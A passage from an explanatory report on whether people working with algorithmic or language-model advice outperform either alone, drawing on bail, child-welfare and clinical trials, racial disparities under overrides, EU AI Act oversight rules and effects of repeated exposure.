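| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two would have alone. The gain for creating content, such as text or images, could be due to chance, since it comes from only 34 effect sizes, but the difference in results between creating content and making decisions was statistically significant.

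One group of researchers used the same interface on several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Compared with accepting all the AI's answers, people's decisions led to 4 fewer correct answers per 100 on the reviews and 17 more on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

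Part of the pattern may have a simpler cause. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Someone who accepts only some of a better adviser's advice will tend to score between what she and the adviser would each score alone, as happened with the hotel reviews. This can't explain the bird result, where the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

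Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular system will perform. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments in which the designers had assigned people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. In those experiments, the human-AI pairs did slightly better than either alone ($g=0.22$), but the gain was not statistically significant.

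These experiments all appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, before today's models existed. If the same pattern holds for newer models, people working with AI will less often do better than either alone on decision tasks, because the AI will more often outperform the person.

### When nobody can see the right answer

The experiments used questions with known answers, but in court the right answer can depend on what would have happened under a different decision. We observe only the outcome of the decision that was made, a problem known as *selective labels*.

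Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and detains 30. Court records show which of the 70 missed a hearing or committed a crime, but nobody knows what the other 30 would have done if released. An algorithm might also have released 70 people, including 10 whom the judge detained. To score the algorithm, researchers need to know how those 10 would have behaved. They can't safely assume the 10 would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, because the judge may have detained them for reasons the records don't include.

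Randomly deciding which cases come with advice solves part of this problem. Let $b$ be the share of all defendants whom the judge releases and who then misbehave, and $s$ the share whom she releases and who behave. Let $g$ be the share who would behave if everyone were released. Her mistakes are the bad releases plus the people she held back unnecessarily:

$$\text{mistakes}=b+(g-s)$$

Nobody can observe $g$, but random assignment makes it the same, on average, with and without advice. It therefore cancels when we subtract one group's mistakes from the other's:

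$$\text{change in mistakes}=(b_{\text{advice}}-b_{\text{none}})-(s_{\text{advice}}-s_{\text{none}})$$

Researchers can count everything on the right-hand side. For example, if advice raises bad releases from 14 to 15 per 100 defendants and good releases from 56 to 59, the judge makes two fewer mistakes per 100.

### A judge in Wisconsin

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues used this reasoning in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024). At a first hearing, the judge either requires cash bail or releases the defendant on a promise to return. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the defendant's risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge saw in randomly selected cases.

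In the published counts from 1,891 cases, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation 69.9% of the time when the judge didn't see it and 75.5% when the judge did. The judge required cash bail about equally often in both groups (25.2% and 25.6%). The advice therefore had some effect on who had to pay, but it didn't make the judge noticeably harsher or more lenient, and it didn't significantly improve accuracy. Because only about six more decisions in 100 matched the advice, there was little room for a large improvement.

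The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could still calculate the highest and lowest error rates its recommendations could have produced, given what is missing from the records. For missing court and for new violent crime, following the tool automatically would have produced significantly more mistakes than the judge made, with or without the tool's advice. Replacing the judge with a large language model would also have made decisions worse.

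This doesn't necessarily mean that the judge predicted behaviour better. In the group without advice, the judge required cash bail in 25.2% of cases, while the tool would have required it in 36.5%. A harsher rule tends to require cash bail from more people who would have behaved well, even if it ranks defendants by risk just as accurately. The recommendations might have done better with a more lenient cutoff.

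### The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, removed this difference in harshness by comparing each bail judge they studied in a large mid-Atlantic city with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. With the release rate fixed, for every low-scoring defendant a judge overrides the algorithm to detain, she releases a high-scoring one. These overrides reduce misconduct only if the defendants she detains are more likely to misbehave than those she releases in their place.

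Angelova and colleagues handled selective labels by using the court's practice of assigning cases to judges almost at random. Suppose judges who release 80% of defendants below a certain risk score see misconduct from 10% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it from 11%. Extending this line to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimated misconduct rate of about 12% for the whole group, including people whom real judges detained. An algorithm that released everyone below that score would have the same rate.

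Judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, so a few judges working with the algorithm did better than either would have alone.

The better judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates to the others, and for similar-looking defendants. The two groups also had similar amounts of experience, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, none of which the algorithm took into account. The other judges were more easily swayed by recent events. They became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else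 had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

These estimates depend on extending the line correctly and on judges having no legitimate goal other than preventing misconduct. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they extended the line in other ways and defined misconduct differently. The law in this setting also requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the second assumption is more reasonable here than it would be in medicine.

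The two court studies may therefore conflict less than they seem. The Wisconsin comparison tested one set of recommendations, which were harsher than the judge's decisions, while Angelova and colleagues tested predictions at each judge's own release rate. The studies also involved different tools, and the Wisconsin trial followed only one judge, who could be unusually good. A court can't determine from either result whether to introduce advice. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) points out that a tool may predict better than judges and still fail to improve their decisions.

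### Fewer injured children in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial with 4,681 children in a Colorado county, where small teams of social workers review reports of possible abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. For a random selection of households, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely each child was to be placed in foster care within two years. The trial measured outcomes for every child using hospital records, which cover children whether or not a social worker visits them.

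Across all the children, hospital admissions with an injury fell by 21%, from 0.17 to about 0.13 per child. The paper's abstract gives a fall of 29%, which seems to refer to children reported in the trial's first year, whom the researchers could follow for longer. The 21% fall is just short of the usual standard for significance ($p=0.068$). A combined index of six signs of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is narrowly significant ($p=0.046$), and all six signs improved. The score was temporarily unavailable in 11% of the cases meant to have one, and those children fared about the same as the control group.

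Teams seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores, rather than investigating more families or more children with high scores. When teams had seen a score, the children they decided not to investigate came to less harm later, though this difference was only marginally significant. Teams also mentioned siblings and custody more often in their notes, and focused more on whether a problem was new. Almost all of the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

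Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised a long family history and left the team more time to think about the current report. The algorithm couldn't use the contents of that report, so a child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse could get a low score, even though state law requires an investigation in such cases.

For the same reason, the law didn't allow a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills modeled one. They assumed that the algorithm would select the 30% of children with the highest scores for investigation, the same share that workers investigated. They also assumed that children whom workers had visited would have been no worse off if the algorithm had not selected them. For children whom only the algorithm would have selected, they tried a range of benefits from a visit.

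These assumptions favour the algorithm. Workers with the score still did slightly better than the algorithm alone for realistic benefits, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial is fairly good evidence that the score helped the teams, but weaker evidence of complementarity, especially since an algorithm that ignores the current allegation is easy to improve on.

### Clinicians with language models

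Researchers can directly measure how well clinicians, a model, and the two together perform on written cases with agreed answers. In an early randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without GPT-4, a language model from 2023. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, although this comparison was exploratory.

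In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues designed a system to make better use of both the clinician's and the AI's opinions. The two assessed each case independently, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Some of the 70 clinicians saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards. In the preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, both groups did better than clinicians with ordinary resources. The AI alone scored highest, but not significantly higher than either group.

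*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians on 16 dermatology questions each. They answered first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. This was not a randomised trial, and some of the improvement in accuracy could have come from thinking about the question twice.

| Study | Clinicians without the model | Clinicians with the model | Model alone |
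|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (diagnosis) | 74% | 76% | 16 points above clinicians without it |
| Everett and colleagues (diagnosis) | 75% | 85% if the AI went first, 82% if second | 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues (dermatology) | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The last figure in the table follows from Chanda and colleagues' published counts. The model was right in 644 of 736 decisions. The physicians' final answers corrected 31 of its errors but replaced 67 of its correct answers with wrong ones, so physicians and model together were right in $644+31-67=608$ decisions. The physicians still did better with the advice than in their own first answers, correcting 110 mistakes and abandoning only 23 correct answers.

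The sources beside each answer didn't reliably help physicians tell good advice from bad. When the model was wrong and physicians had started with the right answer, they kept it in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the model. They kept it in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought at least one source supported the model. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign good and bad sources at random.

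Other trials have compared clinicians with and without a model:

- In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients. The 2026 review reports that GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points, but they took about two minutes longer per case.
- Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, found that physicians diagnosed 49.4% of cases correctly with a specialised model and internet search, and 28.0% with internet search alone. When physicians with the model were wrong, they were also more often highly confident (65.9% of wrong diagnoses against 27.1%).
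- A model for rheumatology called Prof. Valmed saved time but didn't improve accuracy, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026).

Decisions that look better on paper may not improve patients' health. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) estimated that a tool called AI Consult could prevent treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a later trial at 16 Penda clinics, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without such a tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. ReachMD reports that documentation and treatment planning improved, but treatment failed in 2.2% of cases with the tool and 2.0% without it.

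The Kenyan result doesn't rule out a modest benefit. If the two groups of patients were about the same size, chance could move the difference by about 0.6 percentage points either way, and by more if some clinicians are much better than others. The trial could therefore have missed a reduction of about a fifth in treatment failures. Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so better decisions may have little effect within the trial's 14 days.

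### What could reconcile the findings

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing person-model pairs with different baselines. The Colorado score and most of the language models helped people do better than they would have done alone, which is also the usual result in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. Clear cases of a pair doing better than both the person alone and the model alone are much rarer. The bird pictures and the best 10% of bail judges are examples, and in both cases the people were good at the task.

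However skilled they are, a person and a model can do better together than either alone only if the weaker one is right in some cases where the stronger one is wrong. Suppose the model is right in 80 of 100 cases and the person in 70. If the model's 20 errors all fall among the person's 30, choosing between their answers can't get more than 80 right. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 6 cases, and someone who always knew which answer to trust would get 94 right.

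In Chanda and colleagues' study, the model was wrong in 20% of the cases that the physician initially got wrong and 9% of those the physician got right, so their errors overlapped more than they would have by chance. Even so, at least one of them was right in 94% of cases, while the pair was right in 82.6%. Together they could have done better than either alone, but the physicians had no reliable way to tell which answer to believe.

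Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show why even a perfectly rational person may struggle with this. In their model, a person makes a forecast $\phi_H$ of some unknown quantity $\theta$ and sees an AI's forecast, but doesn't know exactly how good the AI is. She can be sure of improving her forecast by using the AI's only if

$$\gamma<\delta\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\phi_H\mid\theta)}{\operatorname{Var}(\phi_H)}.$$

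Here $\gamma$ is the highest possible covariance between her errors and the AI's, and $\delta$ is the lowest possible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth. The fraction is the share of the variation in her own forecasts that is noise. If the two sets of errors tend to point in opposite directions, $\gamma$ is negative and she can safely use the AI's forecast at any minimum level of AI quality. The AI has to be better, or her own forecasts worse, if the errors tend to point the same way.

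Byun and Wilder compared people's and language models' forecasts of real events and social-science results, and found that their errors tended to be in the same direction. Asking the language model to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced this overlap but didn't always remove it.

The Colorado tool may have worked well partly because it was limited. It used only past records, while the teams also knew what the caller had just reported, so the tool and the teams probably made different mistakes. It also gave a score without recommending an action, which left the teams to combine the two kinds of information. Grimon and Mills think group discussion may have helped too, but they had no individual decision-makers to compare with the teams.

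As models improve, people will find it harder to improve results by overriding them. *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 found the correct diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 67% of early emergency cases, compared with about 50–55% for physicians. Newer models are stronger. If a model is right in 95 of 100 yes-or-no cases, a doctor who overrides it ten times lowers its accuracy even if she corrects four of its five errors, because she also reverses six correct answers. She is more likely to help if she overrides only when she knows something the model doesn't, such as that the patient has just refused breakfast.

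## Whether overrides catch errors and whom they affect

The usual argument for keeping a person in the loop is that they will catch the model's mistakes. Testing this directly requires real cases in which the advice was wrong and someone was free to reject it. Researchers could not ethically give child-protection workers false risk scores to create such cases, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caused workers there to be shown incorrect scores.

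### The hotline fault

Workers on Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to "screen in", meaning a social worker investigates the family. From August 2016, they also saw a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool uses county records to predict whether a child will enter foster care or be reported again, and it displays the highest score for any child in the case. If a child's foster-care score is 18 or more, the screen labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", but a worker can still screen it out if a supervisor approves.

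The database sometimes returned zeros instead of a family's real history, which made some scores too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and checked whether workers' decisions more closely matched the original or the recalculated ones. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the county introduced the tool.

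Workers responded to the tool. They still screened in about 45% of all reports, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among cases that qualified for the mandatory label. They also followed the label less often when it was wrong, screening in 66% of the cases that carried it but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake.

The difference was larger for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, hotline workers screened in almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and around 30% of the rest. The social workers who visited these families then accepted more than half of the underscored cases for services, but only 15% of the others. When the correct foster-care score was 18 or more, hotline workers screened in about the same share of cases regardless of the displayed score, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

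Workers could have done this without noticing the fault. They could hear the caller and look up the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. A worker who relied on those records would end up closer to the correct score than to the displayed one. It is encouraging that workers could compensate for an error they hadn't noticed, but doing so depended on separate information and the skill to interpret it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these workers had learned the job before the tool existed, and that people who start later may not do as well.

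In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differs from the score the model should have shown, and even that score could misstate a child's risk. The 57% is not an error rate, because many of the faults were small and some of the mislabelled cases probably deserved an investigation based on what the caller said.

The workers also corrected errors unevenly. Except in the highest band, they treated scores that were too high much like accurate ones, so their overrides protected children whose risk the tool had understated but did less for families who faced an unnecessary investigation because the tool had overstated the risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland courts that found the opposite tendency. Human errors had changed some recommended sentences, and for violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low but discount those that were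 mistakenly high.

### Monitors who knew no more than the model

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) found much less reason for confidence in overrides. In their online experiment, 292 people, most of them students at ETH Zurich, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as family background and favourite subject, and an estimate from either a statistical model or another person. One group had to submit the estimate unchanged, while the other could adjust it first.

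Letting people adjust the model's estimates made the predictions slightly worse. The average error was 17.4 percentile points in the group that couldn't change the estimates and 18.0 in the group that could. The second group changed 63% of the estimates, but they were slightly less likely to change the worst ones. They adjusted 60% of the worst quarter, which were off by at least 26 points, and 64% of the others. When they did adjust one of the worst estimates, they moved it by 9.6 points on average, which would have left most of the error in place even if the change was in the right direction.

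These monitors had very little chance of success, because they saw the same nine facts as the model and never learned how accurate their answers were. An estimate can be far off because a student is unusual for someone with that profile, and nothing on the screen would show this. The experiment shows that permission to override isn't enough, but it doesn't show that people with more information would also fail. A hotline worker has the phone call and the records, whereas an official who reads only the system's own summary is in much the same position as Sele and Chugunova's monitors.

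Wrong advice can also lead people to make errors they might otherwise have avoided. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants in simulated cases with support from a supposed AI, and found that incorrect support affected their judgements.

Extra information helps only if people know which parts matter. The bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study all had facts that the algorithm lacked, but only about one in ten did better by overriding it. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the successful judges were less likely to release people in cases with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The others were more likely to override the algorithm to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although that is a poor predictor of misconduct.

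### How overrides change a racial gap

An audit of a model usually compares its recommendations for different groups. But people experience the implemented action, which also depends on the overrides. For a group $g$, the share who receive some action is

$$A_g=r_g f_g+(1-r_g)\,u_g.$$

Here $r_g$ is the share of group $g$ for whom the model recommends the action, $f_g$ is how often the decision-maker follows those recommendations, and $u_g$ is how often she takes the action when the model didn't recommend it. An audit of the model alone measures only $r_g$. If $f_g$ and $u_g$ differ between groups, the gap in how often the action is taken can be smaller or larger than the gap in how often it is recommended.

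Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that racial disparity in Allegheny County's investigations was smaller under hotline workers' decisions than it would have been if the county had investigated every child the tool rated as high-risk. The county then told the researchers about errors in their data and sent a corrected set, which *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) analyses.

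| Share of children screened in | Black children | White children | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data: tool alone | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 |
| Original data: workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| Corrected data: tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Corrected data: workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Corrected data: workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

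Workers investigated fewer children than the tool alone would have, which may explain part of their smaller gap but not all of it. The tool's gap is well above the workers' 7.1 points at every cutoff with available figures. Based on the published counts, it would have been 11.7 points if the county had investigated only cases with the mandatory label, and 13.9 points if it had investigated medium- and high-risk children.

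The last row of the table shows that workers had a gap of 7.8 points before they saw a score, so they prevented the tool from widening the county's existing gap but hardly narrowed it. An audit of the tool alone would have reported a gap of about 18 points that families in the county never experienced.

A smaller gap doesn't show that workers chose the right children to investigate. With the original data, the tool's decisions looked more accurate than the workers' (51.0% against 46.5%), but with the corrected data they looked less accurate (48.4% against 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is better. They also doubt that foster care placement is a good measure of accuracy, because a decision to investigate can affect whether a child is later placed, and because workers are trying to do more than predict placement.

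A tool can also help narrow racial gaps. In the Colorado trial that found fewer injuries among children, Grimon and Mills report that access to the score reduced racial differences in investigations of low-risk children. They suggest that the score may have prompted workers to compare a low-scoring Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

### Kentucky judges and the lenient default

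In Kentucky, judges' discretion appears to have had the opposite effect, widening the racial gap in lenient bail. The state recommended lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright calculated that if judges had followed this rule in every case, 91.5% of Black defendants and 94.8% of white defendants would have received lenient bail, a gap of 3.3 percentage points. Judges actually gave it to 36.7% and 46.0%, a gap of 9.3 points. If we ignore the few high-risk defendants who also received lenient bail, judges followed about 40% of lenient recommendations for Black defendants and 49% for white defendants.

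These gaps are hard to compare because judges were so much harsher than the rule. If we count refusals of lenient bail instead, the rule would have refused Black defendants 63% more often than white defendants (8.5% against 5.2%), while judges refused them 17% more often (63.3% against 54.0%). Comparing defendants with identical scores gives better evidence, and there Black defendants were still less likely to get lenient bail. That difference didn't come from the score, but it may reflect differences between the cases, because judges also heard about the alleged incident.

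Some of the racial gap in lenient bail arose from differences between judges. Albright found that for every 10-percentage-point increase in the Black share of a judge's defendants, the recommendation's effect fell by 3.8 points, about a quarter of the 15-point average. This pattern can produce a statewide gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose one judge sees 10 Black and 90 white defendants and gives lenient bail to 60% of each group, while another sees 50 of each and gives it to 30%. Together they give lenient bail to 21 of 60 Black defendants (35%) and 69 of 140 white defendants (49%). Auditing the algorithm or checking each judge separately would miss this gap.

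The Kentucky results may not be typical. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of 21 articles that found little evidence that risk tools affect racial and ethnic groups differently, though good studies were scarce. The Wisconsin bail trial found no significant effect on the judge's mistakes, either overall or within racial and gender groups.

### Young defendants in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk assessment for felony sentencing in the early 2000s, mainly to keep low-risk people out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that sentences shifted in line with the scores, but they detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

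Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges systematically treated them more leniently than those scores suggested. A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still consider youth a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac see this leniency as a sign that judges had aims other than reducing risk.

Judges treated young defendants more leniently than the tool advised, but still more harshly than courts had before the tool arrived. The Washington Informer reports from the same research that defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to go to prison or jail after its arrival, and that their sentences became 12% longer compared with those of older defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges' departures from the advice tended to mean longer sentences for Black defendants.

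It is less clear that these overrides kept Virginia from reducing reoffending. An earlier version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* attributes the lack of a decline at least partly to judges' discretion. But in the simulation that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, following the tool's advice every time would have led to less imprisonment and slightly more reoffending. The simulation is also subject to the selective-labels problem, since it assumes that people in prison would have behaved like released people with the same score. The evidence suggests that discretion prevented some of the planned reduction in imprisonment and had a smaller, uncertain effect on crime.

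A test of the Virginia tool alone would have measured how well its scores predict reoffending. A good result would have been correct, but it would not have shown judges' leniency towards young defendants, which affected what the tool achieved.

### When a score changes people's priorities

Risk assessments can also change how much weight people give to risk compared with other considerations, as Green and Chen found in laboratory experiments summarised by Lee and colleagues. This can undermine a policy's goals even when people's predictions become more accurate.

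To see how, suppose a judge detains a defendant when

$$w\,r>h,$$

where $r$ is her estimate of the risk, $w$ is the weight she gives it, and $h$ is the harm of detention. With $w=1$ and $h=0.3$, she releases anyone whose risk is below 30%. She puts one defendant's risk at 28%, so she would release him. The tool shows the correct figure, 25%, which is an even stronger reason to release him. But if the prominent number on her screen makes risk loom larger and raises $w$ to 1.5, her limit drops to 20% and she detains him. Her estimate has improved, and her decision has moved away from the balance between liberty and safety that she would otherwise have struck.

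In a 2019 experiment, Green and Chen also found that an algorithm's advice can affect predictions differently depending on the defendant's race. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants predicted more accurately with the advice than without it, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. False alarms became less common for both Black and white defendants, but the tool's suggestions to raise an estimate influenced participants about a quarter more strongly when the defendant was Black. The participants were not judges deciding real cases, so the size of the effect in court could be quite different.

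Checking the scores could not reveal either effect, because people could respond differently to the same score even if the tool were equally accurate for both groups.

### Laws that require human oversight

Several laws and policies rely on a person to correct a model's mistakes. The EU's data-protection law, for example, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Ben Green, one of the researchers behind the experiments above, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm when people can't reliably correct a tool, because the requirement helps governments justify adopting flawed tools. The caseworker or judge who made the final decision may then take the blame for failures that began with the officials who chose the tool. Green would instead require agencies to show beforehand that a tool suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works,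 and to submit that evidence to public review.

In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, participants who had to submit an estimate unchanged chose the algorithm over an equally accurate person 66% of the time. Letting participants adjust the estimate raised that share by 7 percentage points, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. Participants also strongly favoured keeping a human monitor for important decisions, with an average answer of 75 on a scale from 0 ("never") to 100 ("always").

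The hotline is the best argument for the rules. The fault arose in live database queries, so even a thorough review before launch could have missed it. Workers limited the damage using phone calls and records. A person can also respond to facts that the tool lacks, and someone who has lost her liberty or her child can ask a person to give reasons and reconsider. These are good reasons to give people real power to override, but not to assume that every reviewer can use it well. A legislature could require human oversight and also demand evidence that it works.

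Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for faults and remain aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. But the article doesn't set a standard for how many errors they must catch, or require that they have separate information of the kind that helped the hotline workers.

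*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, gives too little weight to design and context as causes of the bias. In Allegheny County, the staff's training, their access to records and the need for a supervisor's approval were features of the workplace that a provider's warning about automation bias would not have changed.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted in July, leaves its wording unchanged but postpones the rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards are late:

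| Type of system | Date from which Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, including some in policing, courts and public services | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already covered by EU safety laws (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems already on the market by the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly. A public authority that adopts a risk tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applies. The regulation also weakens a duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

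Another change could make it easier to find patterns like Kentucky's. Checking whether officials override advice more often for one ethnic group requires data on people's ethnicity, which EU law treats as especially sensitive. The regulation now allows organisations that use high-risk systems to process such data, under strict safeguards, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it does not require them to check for bias.

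## How repeated use changes people and the data

Many experiments on advice last a single session, but a doctor on a ward may see the same system's recommendations every day for years. She may come to trust them more or stop reading them, and she may lose practice at deciding without them. Engineers also train the next version of the model on records of her decisions, so a change in her behaviour can change later recommendations.

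### Four effects of repeated advice

In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) define four effects of advice on someone who makes many decisions. Each effect is the difference in the average outcome of decision number $t$ between two histories of exposure to advice. The last column uses invented numbers, in which doctors decide correctly in 70 of 100 cases if they have never had advice, 80 when they first see it, 76 after long use, and 66 if the hospital switches it off after long use.

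| Effect | Outcome with | Minus outcome with | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global, $\tau_t$ | Advice on every decision so far, including this one | No advice, now or before | 76 − 70 = +6 |
| Immediate, $\delta_t$ | Advice for the first time on this decision | No advice, now or before | 80 − 70 = +10 |
| Habituation, $\Delta_t$ | Advice on every decision so far, including this one | Advice for the first time on this decision | 76 − 80 = −4 |
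| Skilling, $\lambda_t$ | Advice on every earlier decision but not this one | No advice, now or before | 66 − 70 = −4 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, $\tau_t=\delta_t+\Delta_t$. A trial that measured only the global effect would show a gain of 6, but not that the advice initially produced a gain of 10. An immediate effect of −4 and a habituation effect of +10 would give the same total, but in that case doctors would need to practice with the system before using it on patients.

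A negative habituation effect can have opposite causes. Doctors may have started to accept wrong advice, or they may have grown tired of the system and started to ignore correct advice. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which. Where the right answer eventually becomes known, a hospital could also check whether doctors now agree more often with wrong recommendations or less often with correct ones.

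Researchers rarely study these effects. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic advice, published between January 2023 and June 2026, in which some people received advice repeatedly. Only 51 (18.6%) addressed how the effect of the advice changed with repeated use or whether it lasted after the advice stopped. Most of the others would have been unlikely to detect much change, since the median number of decisions per person was 28 and three quarters of the trials used laboratory tasks or written cases.

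### How randomising case by case can mislead

In 52 of the trials, researchers randomised individual decisions, so the same person usually decided some cases with advice and others without it. The comparison is fair only if seeing advice in one case does not affect the person's decision in the next.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) describes a Wisconsin bail trial with this design, in which the judge saw the risk assessment in even-numbered cases but not in odd-numbered ones. A judge who wants to treat defendants consistently might ignore a score that is available for only half of them, but use it if it were available for all. In the simplest version of the paper's model, the judge follows advice only after the share of past cases with advice passes some threshold. If that threshold is 60%, a trial that shows advice in half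 the cases will find almost no effect, even though showing it in every case would change many decisions. The trial's researchers tested for spillover between cases and found none, but they acknowledged that the test may have been too weak.

Growing reliance has a similar effect. Suppose a doctor chooses between two options and the model recommends the right one 80% of the time. Without advice, her choice matches the model's 60% of the time. Seeing the advice raises this to 70%, and constant exposure eventually raises it to 90%. If her agreement has nothing to do with whether the advice is right in a particular case, her accuracy goes from 56% to 74%, a gain of 18 points. In a trial that shows advice in a random half of cases, she builds up only half of the extra reliance, reaches 80% agreement, and gains 12 points. For long trials, Wang and Baiocchi give the error as

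$$-(1-p)(2\mu-1)\beta,$$

where $p$ is the share of cases with advice, $\mu$ is how often the advice is right, and $\beta$ is the extra agreement that constant exposure produces. Here it is $-0.5\times0.6\times0.2$, or 6 points too low.

Alert fatigue inflates the estimated benefit of the advice, because doctors who see half of the alerts tire of them less than doctors who see them all. A loss of skill would also inflate it, because the advice is compared with the same doctors' unassisted decisions, which would have become worse.

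Wang and Baiocchi would instead assign each person to a schedule. Some people always have advice and some never do, while others start or stop at staggered times. People who have just started show the immediate effect, and people who have just stopped show the skilling effect. But in simulations of growing reliance, this design needed at least 175 decision-makers to estimate the average global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation when exposure had a strong influence, and at least 3,678 when it had a weak one. The median trial in their review had 89. A hospital that wants to know only the global effect would do better to assign each doctor to advice or no advice for the whole trial, or to assign whole wards if colleagues are likely to influence one another.

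### When approval becomes a habit

Some of the clearest recent figures on fading attention come from programming. AI agents that write software often need permission before they run a command, so a programmer may face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. Approving a command is different from following a recommendation, but people could form a habit of accepting in either case.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most commands are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, perhaps because they read plans more carefully or because plans contain more to disagree with.

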